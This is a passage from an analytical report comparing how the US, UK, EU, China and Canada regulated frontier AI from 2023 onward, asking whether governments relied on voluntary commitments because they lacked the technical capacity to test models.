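Other critics objected to industry's role. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said that established firms like such arrangements because the rules will suit them. WilmerHale's lawyers agreed that the commitments lacked any enforcement mechanism, but still called them the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI.

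Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) of the Hudson Institute made the opposite complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, they argued that the agreement was "anything but voluntary" because the White House had planned and coordinated it, and might have offered concessions to companies that signed or threatened those that refused. They gave no evidence of a threat. They also observed that willing companies could have signed from home, but this is weak evidence of pressure, since executives have plenty of reasons to want a photograph with the president.

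Their better evidence was a Washington Post report in which an unnamed official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that breaking the commitments might count as a deceptive practice, which federal law forbids. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that the FTC could enforce an agreement to which it was not a party. That objection seems mistaken, because the FTC has long brought deception cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, to which it was not a party either. A more serious obstacle, which the Post noted, was that the pledge had no specific deadlines or reporting requirements. The FTC might have had a case against a company that promised watermarks and added none, but it would have had trouble proving that a company had failed to prioritize research on bias.

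The two complaints are compatible because signing a promise is different from keeping it. A chief executive would probably have found it awkward to refuse a president who was also drafting an executive order on AI. Signing was still easy, because the text contained so few duties that anyone could check. More practically, Fist suggested that the White House pair the commitments with ways for companies to prove they had kept them, especially on security. Companies could have done this without a government laboratory, for instance by hiring an outside auditor.

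### The executive order as a test

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for mandatory reporting by developers of the most powerful AI models. The government had hardly any more testers than in July. If a shortage of testers had ruled out binding requirements, as the strong form of the capacity claim holds, Biden should still have been relying on voluntary commitments.

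He imposed a legal duty instead. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this means a general-purpose model good enough at dangerous tasks, such as designing biological weapons, to pose a serious risk to national security. Companies had to report:

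- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
- who held the model's weights and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that size, running at full capacity, would take under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, no model on sale in October 2023 had been trained with that much computation, so the duty would first apply to the next generation of models, much as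 the July commitments did.

A compute threshold lets officials decide which models are covered without testing them. A company can work out a model's total training compute from its chips and running time before training begins. The July phrase "overall more powerful", by contrast, requires someone to judge how good a model is. A compute threshold is crude, because a model below it can still be dangerous and one above it harmless. But even without a testing team, officials could have used one to write a measurable scope in July if they had wanted to.

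A lack of legal authority does not fully explain why the White House settled for voluntary commitments in July, since the reporting duty in Biden's October executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that presidents had routinely used the act to oversee companies for national security, and that Donald Trump had used it during the Covid pandemic. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that Biden had overreached because Congress meant the act for tangible problems with supply and production, and that parts of the order had no basis in the statute. Officials may have foreseen such a challenge in July and preferred promises that nobody could challenge in court, though none is on record as saying so.

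Even on the administration's reading, the act gave it only some of the powers it would have needed. Officials could demand information for the government, but Buchanan said they had no power to require more secure AI systems. Biden's order turned parts of the July commitments on red-teaming and security into a duty to report to the government, and asked Commerce only for guidance on labelling. Roll Call overstated the order's effect when it wrote that it "codifies" the commitments, because Biden did not make the others binding.

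The White House said in July that it was already developing an executive order, and the main change by October was that officials had finished drafting it. Agreeing on a text with seven willing companies took less time than writing tasks for much of the federal government. The July commitments may also have made it easier to require companies to share test results with the Commerce Department in October, because companies that had publicly agreed to test their models could hardly object. This sequence supports the officials who said they had used voluntary commitments for speed.

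The order is much better evidence for the weaker claim that limited capacity shaped what governments asked for. Companies still did the testing, and officials gained no right to test a model themselves or to stop its release. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of "any" tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. A company that had run none would have had nothing to hand over, so Buchanan's later statement that the order made sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests" goes further than this interim rule.

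Biden also used the order to start building the missing capacity. He told the Energy Department, which had the weapons experts, to develop its own tools for evaluating whether AI could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, as far as its budget allowed. He gave no department the same task for self-replication, which the government knew little about, and left the companies to report any tests they had run. The July text had left both subjects to the companies. The October split fits the idea that expertise determined who did the testing. Secrecy could also explain part of it, since companies cannot lawfully test a model against classified weapons designs.

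The government gained the power to demand AI companies' test results well before it had enough people to judge whether the companies had tested for the right things. In late January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report to Commerce. The same fact sheet described a new campaign to hire AI specialists across government. AIP reported that NIST had frozen hiring by that May.

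Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. Zients had wanted legislation to "hardwire" the companies' promises, but Congress had not passed any. The July 2023 commitments were still in force by their own terms because no regulation had replaced them, but the government had lost its only legal means of learning the companies' test results.

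## Why did Britain build a testing team and not legislate?

British ministers had ruled out a new AI law for the time being before they had any public plan to test frontier models. Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government was waiting because it did not yet understand the technology well enough to write laws about it. American officials in 2023 talked mostly about speed and Congress. Sunak's reason was much closer to the claim that governments relied on voluntary commitments because they lacked technical capacity, so Britain is a good place to test that claim.

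### The decision of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Parliament with a white paper, a formal statement of government policy that often precedes a bill. The paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), listed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It gave no regulator new powers. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to take account of the principles, but they would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked.

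Ministers' main reason for not legislating was economic. Donelan warned that legislating too early would burden businesses, and she presented the freedom to set British rules after leaving the EU as an advantage. Ministers called specific action on foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) "premature" and warned that it could harm innovation, adoption and the British AI industry. They also wrote that researchers had not agreed on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do, and hiring more civil servants would not have settled that disagreement.

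The British government gave regulators responsibility for AI even though it had found that many of them had gaps in their technical knowledge of it. The government also admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, so under its plan nobody was clearly in charge of GPT-4.

In the white paper, ministers suggested that the law might one day require developers to report models above a certain size, a rule that would not need testers. They noted that compute is easier to measure than data or talent. Biden imposed a similar duty seven months later. Britain consulted the public on measuring compute but never legislated.

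### What the Taskforce was for

The team that became Britain's testing body began as industrial policy. The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, as part of a review of foreign and defence policy, and in April gave it an initial £100 million. The government said the taskforce would secure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* reported that it would help public services benefit from generative AI and keep the country competitive. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

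Safety research had become a leading priority by June, when the UK government announced the Taskforce's new chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Taskforce then changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce and started hiring people who could evaluate models.

So waiting for their testers' results cannot be why ministers held back from legislating in March. Sunak may still have meant what he said in October, though the policy came before that argument for it. At the end of May hundreds of AI experts had signed a statement, which he quoted, comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Hogarth's team had begun its work over the summer.

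### Sunak's argument

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had incentives to build the best models fastest. He therefore argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

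He then refused to "rush to regulate" as "a point of principle", because his government would always presume in favour of encouraging innovation. Almost as an afterthought, he also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". His answer was to build the government's own ability to evaluate models, in what he called the world's first AI Safety Institute.

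Building a testing team first implies an order in which the government learns to test models, its testers find out what the models can do, and legislators then know what to forbid. There are good reasons for this order. A statute written in October 2023 might have fixed the wrong tests in law for years, and Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 that governments without measurement teams would legislate badly.

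But Sunak did not say how much understanding would be enough, or who would decide when the government had reached it. Since developers release more capable models every year, a government that waits until it fully understands them may never legislate.

The argument also applies only to some laws. Parliament did not need to know what a model could do before requiring developers to hand it over for testing or to report serious accidents. A law on access would have helped the government learn faster, as Sunak wanted. He relied on goodwill instead, telling his audience that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". He may have feared losing that goodwill. Most of the leading developers were American, and a company that disliked a British access law could have released its models in Britain late or not at all.

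### What companies and governments agreed at Bletchley

A week after the speech, on the second day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak chaired a session on safety testing. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union took part, along with executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China, which Sunak had invited to the summit, is not on the list of participants.

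The UK Government published the outcome as a chair's statement, the host's account of what the session had settled. Participants recognised the importance of working together to test next-generation models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after release. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. They planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public-sector testing and to share results where they safely could. Common standards would follow "in due course".

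Britain committed to something more definite, which was to have its new institute's evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

None of this was legally binding, and the participants expressed only a "shared ambition" to put the statement into practice. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to delay a release if a test went badly. Governments did not have to do the testing themselves, since they could rely on a private laboratory for the external evaluation.

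Sunak described the result more boldly than his officials did. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported that in his closing speech he called it a "landmark agreement" and said governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. A UK government press release claimed a move away from leaving responsibility for determining safety "solely with the companies", which is a fair description of the text.

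The difference mattered the following year, when the institute failed to get some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access, in contravention of the Bletchley agreement. The MPs' complaint was reasonable given the spirit of the summit, but the agreement's text contained very little that a company could contravene.

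### Votes and investment

Sunak's Conservatives had a majority in the House of Commons, so deadlock cannot explain the British choice. Ministers had even boasted in the white paper of their parliamentary system's "reliable ability to introduce targeted measures" when new evidence arrived. They may have been short of time, with an election due by January 2025, but a bill limited to access or reporting could have been brief.

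Competition for investment fits the record better. Ministers wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to build, test and use AI. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak praised the country's tax and visa rules and pointed out that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters. Safety was part of this pitch, since he expected leadership in safe AI to bring jobs and investment. A testing institute that helped companies find faults in their models suited this strategy, while a regulator that could block a release might have deterred those companies.

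The evidence is circumstantial, because it consists of ministers' public statements and no draft bill is known to have been abandoned to please investors. But ministers gave the economic reason in both March and October, whereas Sunak's argument about building testing capability appeared only after the team existed. Concern for investment probably accounts for most of the refusal to legislate, while the lack of technical capacity better explains why the government built a testing team instead.

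### The critics

One expert, quoted by the Science Media Centre after the October speech, pointed out that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework, "yet seems content to continue to allow this to happen anyway". The expert also saw no mechanism for limiting harm once the government had found a problem, and objected that the plans left out narrower, task-specific AI, which made up most of the AI already in use.

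Parliamentary committees disagreed about how to handle AI. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks, and warned of a growing danger of regulatory capture. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported that Hogarth himself was uneasy about private companies defining what counted as the frontier. The Lords committee also argued for mandatory safety tests. That May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee accepted in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that leaving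 AI to existing sector regulators was right.

### The bill that did not appear

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said that "wait and see" had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", and rejected the claim that it was too soon to legislate. In the same debate, the Conservative peer Mark Harper praised the institute his party had founded and supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. The proposal was close to the duty his party had expected to introduce in 2023.

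Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in 2026, made AI more prominent in government but gave no one new legal powers over developers. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reported that in July he broke up the technology department, brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the Cabinet and moved the institute under a new AI Taskforce that reports to him. In September a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

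Narayan defended that framework differently from Sunak. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he told a committee that government could regulate better when it could name particular risks, and that developers were subject to existing laws, such as those on privacy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he went further at Labour's autumn conference, claiming that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim was overstated, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing and a developer can buy licences. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training models in Britain would not cover models trained in California and sold to British users.

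On 12 October, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing, he sounded readier to act. He promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The duty to report might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. Some peers wanted the government to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* noted that Lord Tarassenko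 had proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the government's testing institute, and that the government was resisting the idea of a single regulator.

On 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise but found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of any legal power to obtain models or stop a release. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce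 the rules, which would add enforcement to Sunak's order of work.

If ignorance had been the main obstacle, three years of testing should have brought a law closer. Defenders of waiting could reply that the government still does not fully understand the technology. Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that the institute believed AI might outrun human oversight, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Despite this uncertainty, Burnham wanted developers to report incidents and independent experts to assess how they managed risks, but he sought these safeguards through an international "Manchester compact". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he hoped the G20 countries would sign it in November 2027.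 In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

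## Did the EU, China and Canada also fall back on voluntary pledges?

Canada also fell back on voluntary pledges. The European Union asked companies for pledges too, but mainly to cover the years before a binding law took effect. China went straight to binding rules. There is no public evidence that any of the three had a team able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in 2023. If a shortage of testers leads governments to rely on voluntary commitments, all three should have relied on them.

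### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He acted alone under a rule for urgent cases, and the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April. He relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, which lets a national authority restrict a company's use of data during an investigation. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

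Stanzione gave four main reasons. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong information about real people. The company did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. An official could find most of this by reading the website and using the chatbot, but the question of legal basis needed a lawyer.

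The board talked to OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them. Among other things, it had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and ask users in Italy for their age. It also had to submit a plan for stricter age checks by the end of May and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the nine concerned weapons, hacking or any other dangerous ability, or required OpenAI to let officials test the model.

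The Garante let ChatGPT return at the end of April, after OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people in the EU a new form to refuse the use of their data in training, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The episode took four weeks, compared with the eleven weeks the White House took to get its promises.

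The Garante had less success when it tried to punish OpenAI. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for allegedly never running the information campaign. On 18 March 2026 Rome's ordinary court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine, holding that the case had belonged to the Irish regulator since February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised base in the EU. The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stressed when the reasoning came out in May. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European privacy authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. It still credited the Italian ban with real changes to the product, and argued that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. That is plausible,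 since OpenAI made several of them within weeks of losing the Italian market.

Italy is only a partial test of the claim about technical capacity. Its regulator could act without testers because it did not need to measure what the model could do. But it was able to act in March because an existing law covered the company, and the White House had no equivalent for AI.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

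The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few and require certification for others, such as some medical uses. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use. As late as June 2023, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, was still describing transparency duties as the rules that would apply to ChatGPT (Breton (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*).

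The European Parliament wanted rules for foundation models in the law itself. On 18 November, with negotiations nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper opposing this. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments preferred a code of conduct, under which developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer.

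France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They did not cite a shortage of people to check foundation models. Industry also influenced their position. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, two of the few European companies building such models, had lobbied against strict rules. Competition and industry influence explain the three governments' preference for a code of conduct better than a lack of technical capacity does. Italy's government took this position less than eight months after the country's independent privacy regulator had stopped ChatGPT.

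Parliament mostly won in the talks that began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. But the losing side also got something, since developers would carry out the new duties through codes of practice that industry would help write, according to the Commission, as IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* reported.

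The law has two levels of duty, and European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains both. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the authorities when they ask
- inform the businesses that build on the model
- have a policy for obeying copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the higher level.

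That level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The law presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Commission can add others, for example because they have very many users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

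Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to "perform model evaluation" itself, using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which is roughly what the White House called red-teaming. Its other duties are to reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. It can show compliance by following the code of practice or by persuading the Commission that it has complied in some other way. The Commission therefore learns about a model mainly from the company that built it.

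Unlike the July commitments, the EU's rules let the Commission check whether companies comply. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In December 2023 the EU had hardly anybody to use these powers. The Commission only set up its AI Office in January 2024. It also planned a scientific panel of independent experts to help classify and test models. A year after the deal, its in-house researchers were still working out what counted as a general-purpose model and which ones posed a systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice with comments from over 1,000 interested parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

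The AI Act is the clearest evidence against the strong form of the capacity claim. The EU was about as short of testers as the United States, yet it passed binding rules that covered frontier models and required evaluations whose quality only a tester could judge. It did this by making companies responsible for testing and leaving technical details until later.

A lack of technical capacity plausibly affected when the EU's rules would apply, but it did not make voluntary commitments necessary. Legislators gave developers until August 2025 to comply, and the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, so officials had time to hire after the law passed. Washington could have done the same if Congress had been willing.

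### Why the Commission wanted a pact as well

Breton announced the idea of an AI Pact on 24 May 2023, after meeting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He said they had agreed that Europe could not afford to wait until the regulation "actually becomes applicable". Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, wrote that the law might take up to three years to apply in full, even if negotiators finished that year. In June Breton gave the expected date as 2026 and said he would visit San Francisco to discuss the pact with the heads of Meta and OpenAI. VOA Africa reported that Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, wanted to agree minimum standards with the United States before any legislation took effect.

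Breton's reason was that European laws take time to apply. He wanted companies to start early on duties they would have anyway, and he also told members of the European Parliament that the EU must not slow down innovation. He did not mention a shortage of people to test models in either his May or June remarks.

The pact was slow for an emergency measure. More than 550 organisations answered a call for interest in November 2023, according to CIO Dive, but the first hundred or so companies did not sign until 25 September 2024 (European Commission, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*, 2024). That was sixteen months after Breton's meeting with Pichai. The AI Act had been in force for eight weeks by then, although most of its duties did not yet apply.

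The pledges also had little to do with frontier models. The core pledges, which did not require any testing, were to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify which of a company's systems the law would probably treat as high-risk, and to teach staff about AI. More than half of the companies made further promises, such as labelling some AI-generated content. Accenture, Mastercard, Porsche and Booking.com were among the first to sign, and companies like these mostly use AI models built by others.

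The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reports that by December 2025 more than 230 companies had made pledges and the wider network had 3,265 members. These figures give some indication of interest in the law but don't show whether anyone kept a promise. Companies did have a practical reason to take the pledges seriously, because most of the promised work would help them comply with the law later, whereas the White House's signatories faced no compliance deadline.

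### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and polices online content, circulated draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version on 10 July with six other regulators, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The police ministry and the broadcasting regulator were among them. The CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. The rules did not need a legislative vote because the regulators used existing powers under laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, which Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists in its translation of the measures.

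The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company keeps for its own research. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, summarises the main duties. Content must fit "socialist core values" and not endanger public safety or social stability. Companies must use lawful training data, protect privacy, prevent discrimination, label what their models produce and deal with complaints.

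Chinese regulators softened the rules before finishing them. The April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final text calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, and one article encourages innovative uses of the technology. The government worried about holding back its industry, even though it has few formal limits on its power.

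A service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the CAC. China already had a filing system, created in 2022 for the algorithms that recommend videos and news. In principle, the authorities only record what a company files, but in practice companies waited for approval before opening a chatbot to the public.

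A company first assessed its own service or hired someone to do so, then sent the report to the CAC's local office. Officials could ask for changes, and press reports in 2024 described them testing models with batches of questions before letting a service open. The measures also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help.

The tests were mainly about content. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This technical document later became the basis of a national standard. It required a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company's assessors had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model and find at least 90 per cent of the answers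 acceptable. The questions covered banned political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of other people's rights. The CAC had approved the first chatbots by the end of August 2023, nearly six months before the document was published, so the early reviews had no such published test to follow.

These checks suited the CAC's skills, because it had many people with the political training to decide whether an answer about the Communist Party was acceptable. Judging whether an answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon takes a biologist. It is unclear how many officials in China could have done this in 2023, because the government published no figures on its staff.

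China gives the capacity claim some support, because its regulators made binding rules about political content, which they could check, and left other dangers mostly to the companies. But the Party would probably have regulated political content first even if its officials had been more skilled, because control of public speech is one of its priorities. Both explanations predict the same rules, so the Chinese case does not show which is right. The measures are also not a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because they did not require tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

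### Canada's code and its lost bill

Canada is the closest match to the United States. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act was to regulate "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. The House of Commons passed the bill at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to a committee.

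ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. The Government of Canada's briefing note for ministers, *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, traces the code to an "urgent need for guardrails" and describes a consultation in the summer of 2023. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, announced the code on 27 September (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023).

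Canada's code has six principles: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. Companies that sign it agree to assess the impact of their systems, test them for bias, publish information about them and act on incidents. It is broader than the White House text because it applies to companies that run AI systems as well as those that build them, but it is no easier to enforce. Companies test their own systems. The code asks developers of public systems to arrange outside audits before release, but it gives officials no role in choosing the auditor or reading the results.

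Champagne called the code a "critical bridge" to the time when the act would take effect. Mulligan used nearly the same image for the July commitments, although Canada had a bill in committee and the White House had none. Biden presented his commitments as a response to the dangers of powerful new technology. Champagne also spoke of risks, but he argued that public trust would speed up the use of AI, and much of his release was about economic opportunity. Neither the announcement nor the briefing note gave a lack of government testers as a reason for choosing a voluntary code.

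The Canadian government probably lacked testers. Canadian universities had trained many of the world's leading AI researchers, but the government did not open an AI safety institute until November 2024. Ministers were nevertheless ready to legislate in 2022, which suggests they did not think they needed testers before passing a law, although the bill's loose wording also let them put off the hard technical questions.

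The bill never became law. It had been in committee for more than a year and a half when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and had the parliamentary session ended. *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, by the law firm MLT Aikins, explained that this ended all unfinished bills and that a new government would have to start again. The code, which was supposed to lead to the law, outlasted the bill, and the OECD policy database entry *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026) still described it as a current commitment in July 2026.

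### The five governments compared

| | Technical capacity in 2023 | Main instrument | What it asked of developers | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons experts and large computers, but no known team of frontier-model testers | Voluntary commitments in July; a legal duty to report from October, revoked in January 2025 | Test models and publish reports; later, give test results to the government | Companies |
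| United Kingdom | One frontier AI researcher in the responsible department in June, then a growing team | Promises of access and the Bletchley statement; no new law | Let government testers examine models | Companies, and from 2024 a government institute with their consent |
| European Union | Some researchers and large computers; no AI Office until 2024 | Binding AI Act, with duties from August 2025; voluntary AI Pact meanwhile | Document models; evaluate the most powerful and reduce their risks | Companies, with a right for the Commission to test |
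| China | Experienced content regulators; number of model testers unknown | Binding measures from August 2023 | Keep content within the rules, assess the service and file the algorithm | Companies, then officials |
| Canada | No known testing team | Voluntary code in September 2023; the bill died in January 2025 | Assess risks, test for bias and report incidents | Companies and auditors they hired |

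The comparison most strongly supports explanations based on legal authority and legislative politics. The Garante and the CAC acted quickly because they could use existing laws. The EU had a bill in its last stages, so it could add rules for general-purpose models in a few months of bargaining. Canada also had a bill but ran out of time to pass it, and Congress never came close to passing one. In all these cases, the available law predicts the choice of instrument better than the number of testers does. Britain is an exception, because ministers there had the votes to legislate and chose not to.

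Speed also looks more important than it did from the American record alone. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Ottawa all described voluntary pledges as a stopgap until a law was in place. They may have been repeating a convenient phrase, but the Commission's explanation is believable because it had a law on the way.

Competition for investment, which mattered in Britain, also helps to explain the position France, Germany and Italy took in November 2023. Scientific uncertainty is a weaker explanation, because European legislators knew as little about the future abilities of these models as anyone else, yet they wrote general duties and left the details to a code.

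The evidence is consistent with the weak form of the capacity claim. All five governments made developers the first to test their own models, and the only official pre-release testing in 2023 for which there is much evidence was China's testing of content. But convenience could have produced much the same pattern, since developers have their models first.

Five cases are too few to settle whether governments relied on voluntary commitments because they lacked technical capacity. None of the five governments had a strong team of frontier-model testers in 2023, so they cannot be compared with one that did. The cases show that limited capacity did not force a government to rely on promises, but they cannot show what the White House would have done with a hundred good testers.

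The cases also influenced one another. Washington consulted Canada, among other governments, on the July commitments. Cohere, a Canadian developer whose chief executive welcomed the Canadian code, had signed the American commitments two weeks earlier. France, Germany and Italy based their proposal on principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn. Nearly all the evidence against the strong form therefore comes from one law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before frontier models drew much political attention.

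## Who did the technical work that governments could not do in 2023?

Non-profits, security firms, think tanks and volunteers did much of the technical work, usually on terms that an AI company or a private donor had set. Governments could get expert help this way within weeks, but they rarely controlled which models the experts saw and often had no right to what the experts learned.

### The tests of GPT-4

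OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, biological and nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI chose all of them, and it acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection probably influenced what they looked for.

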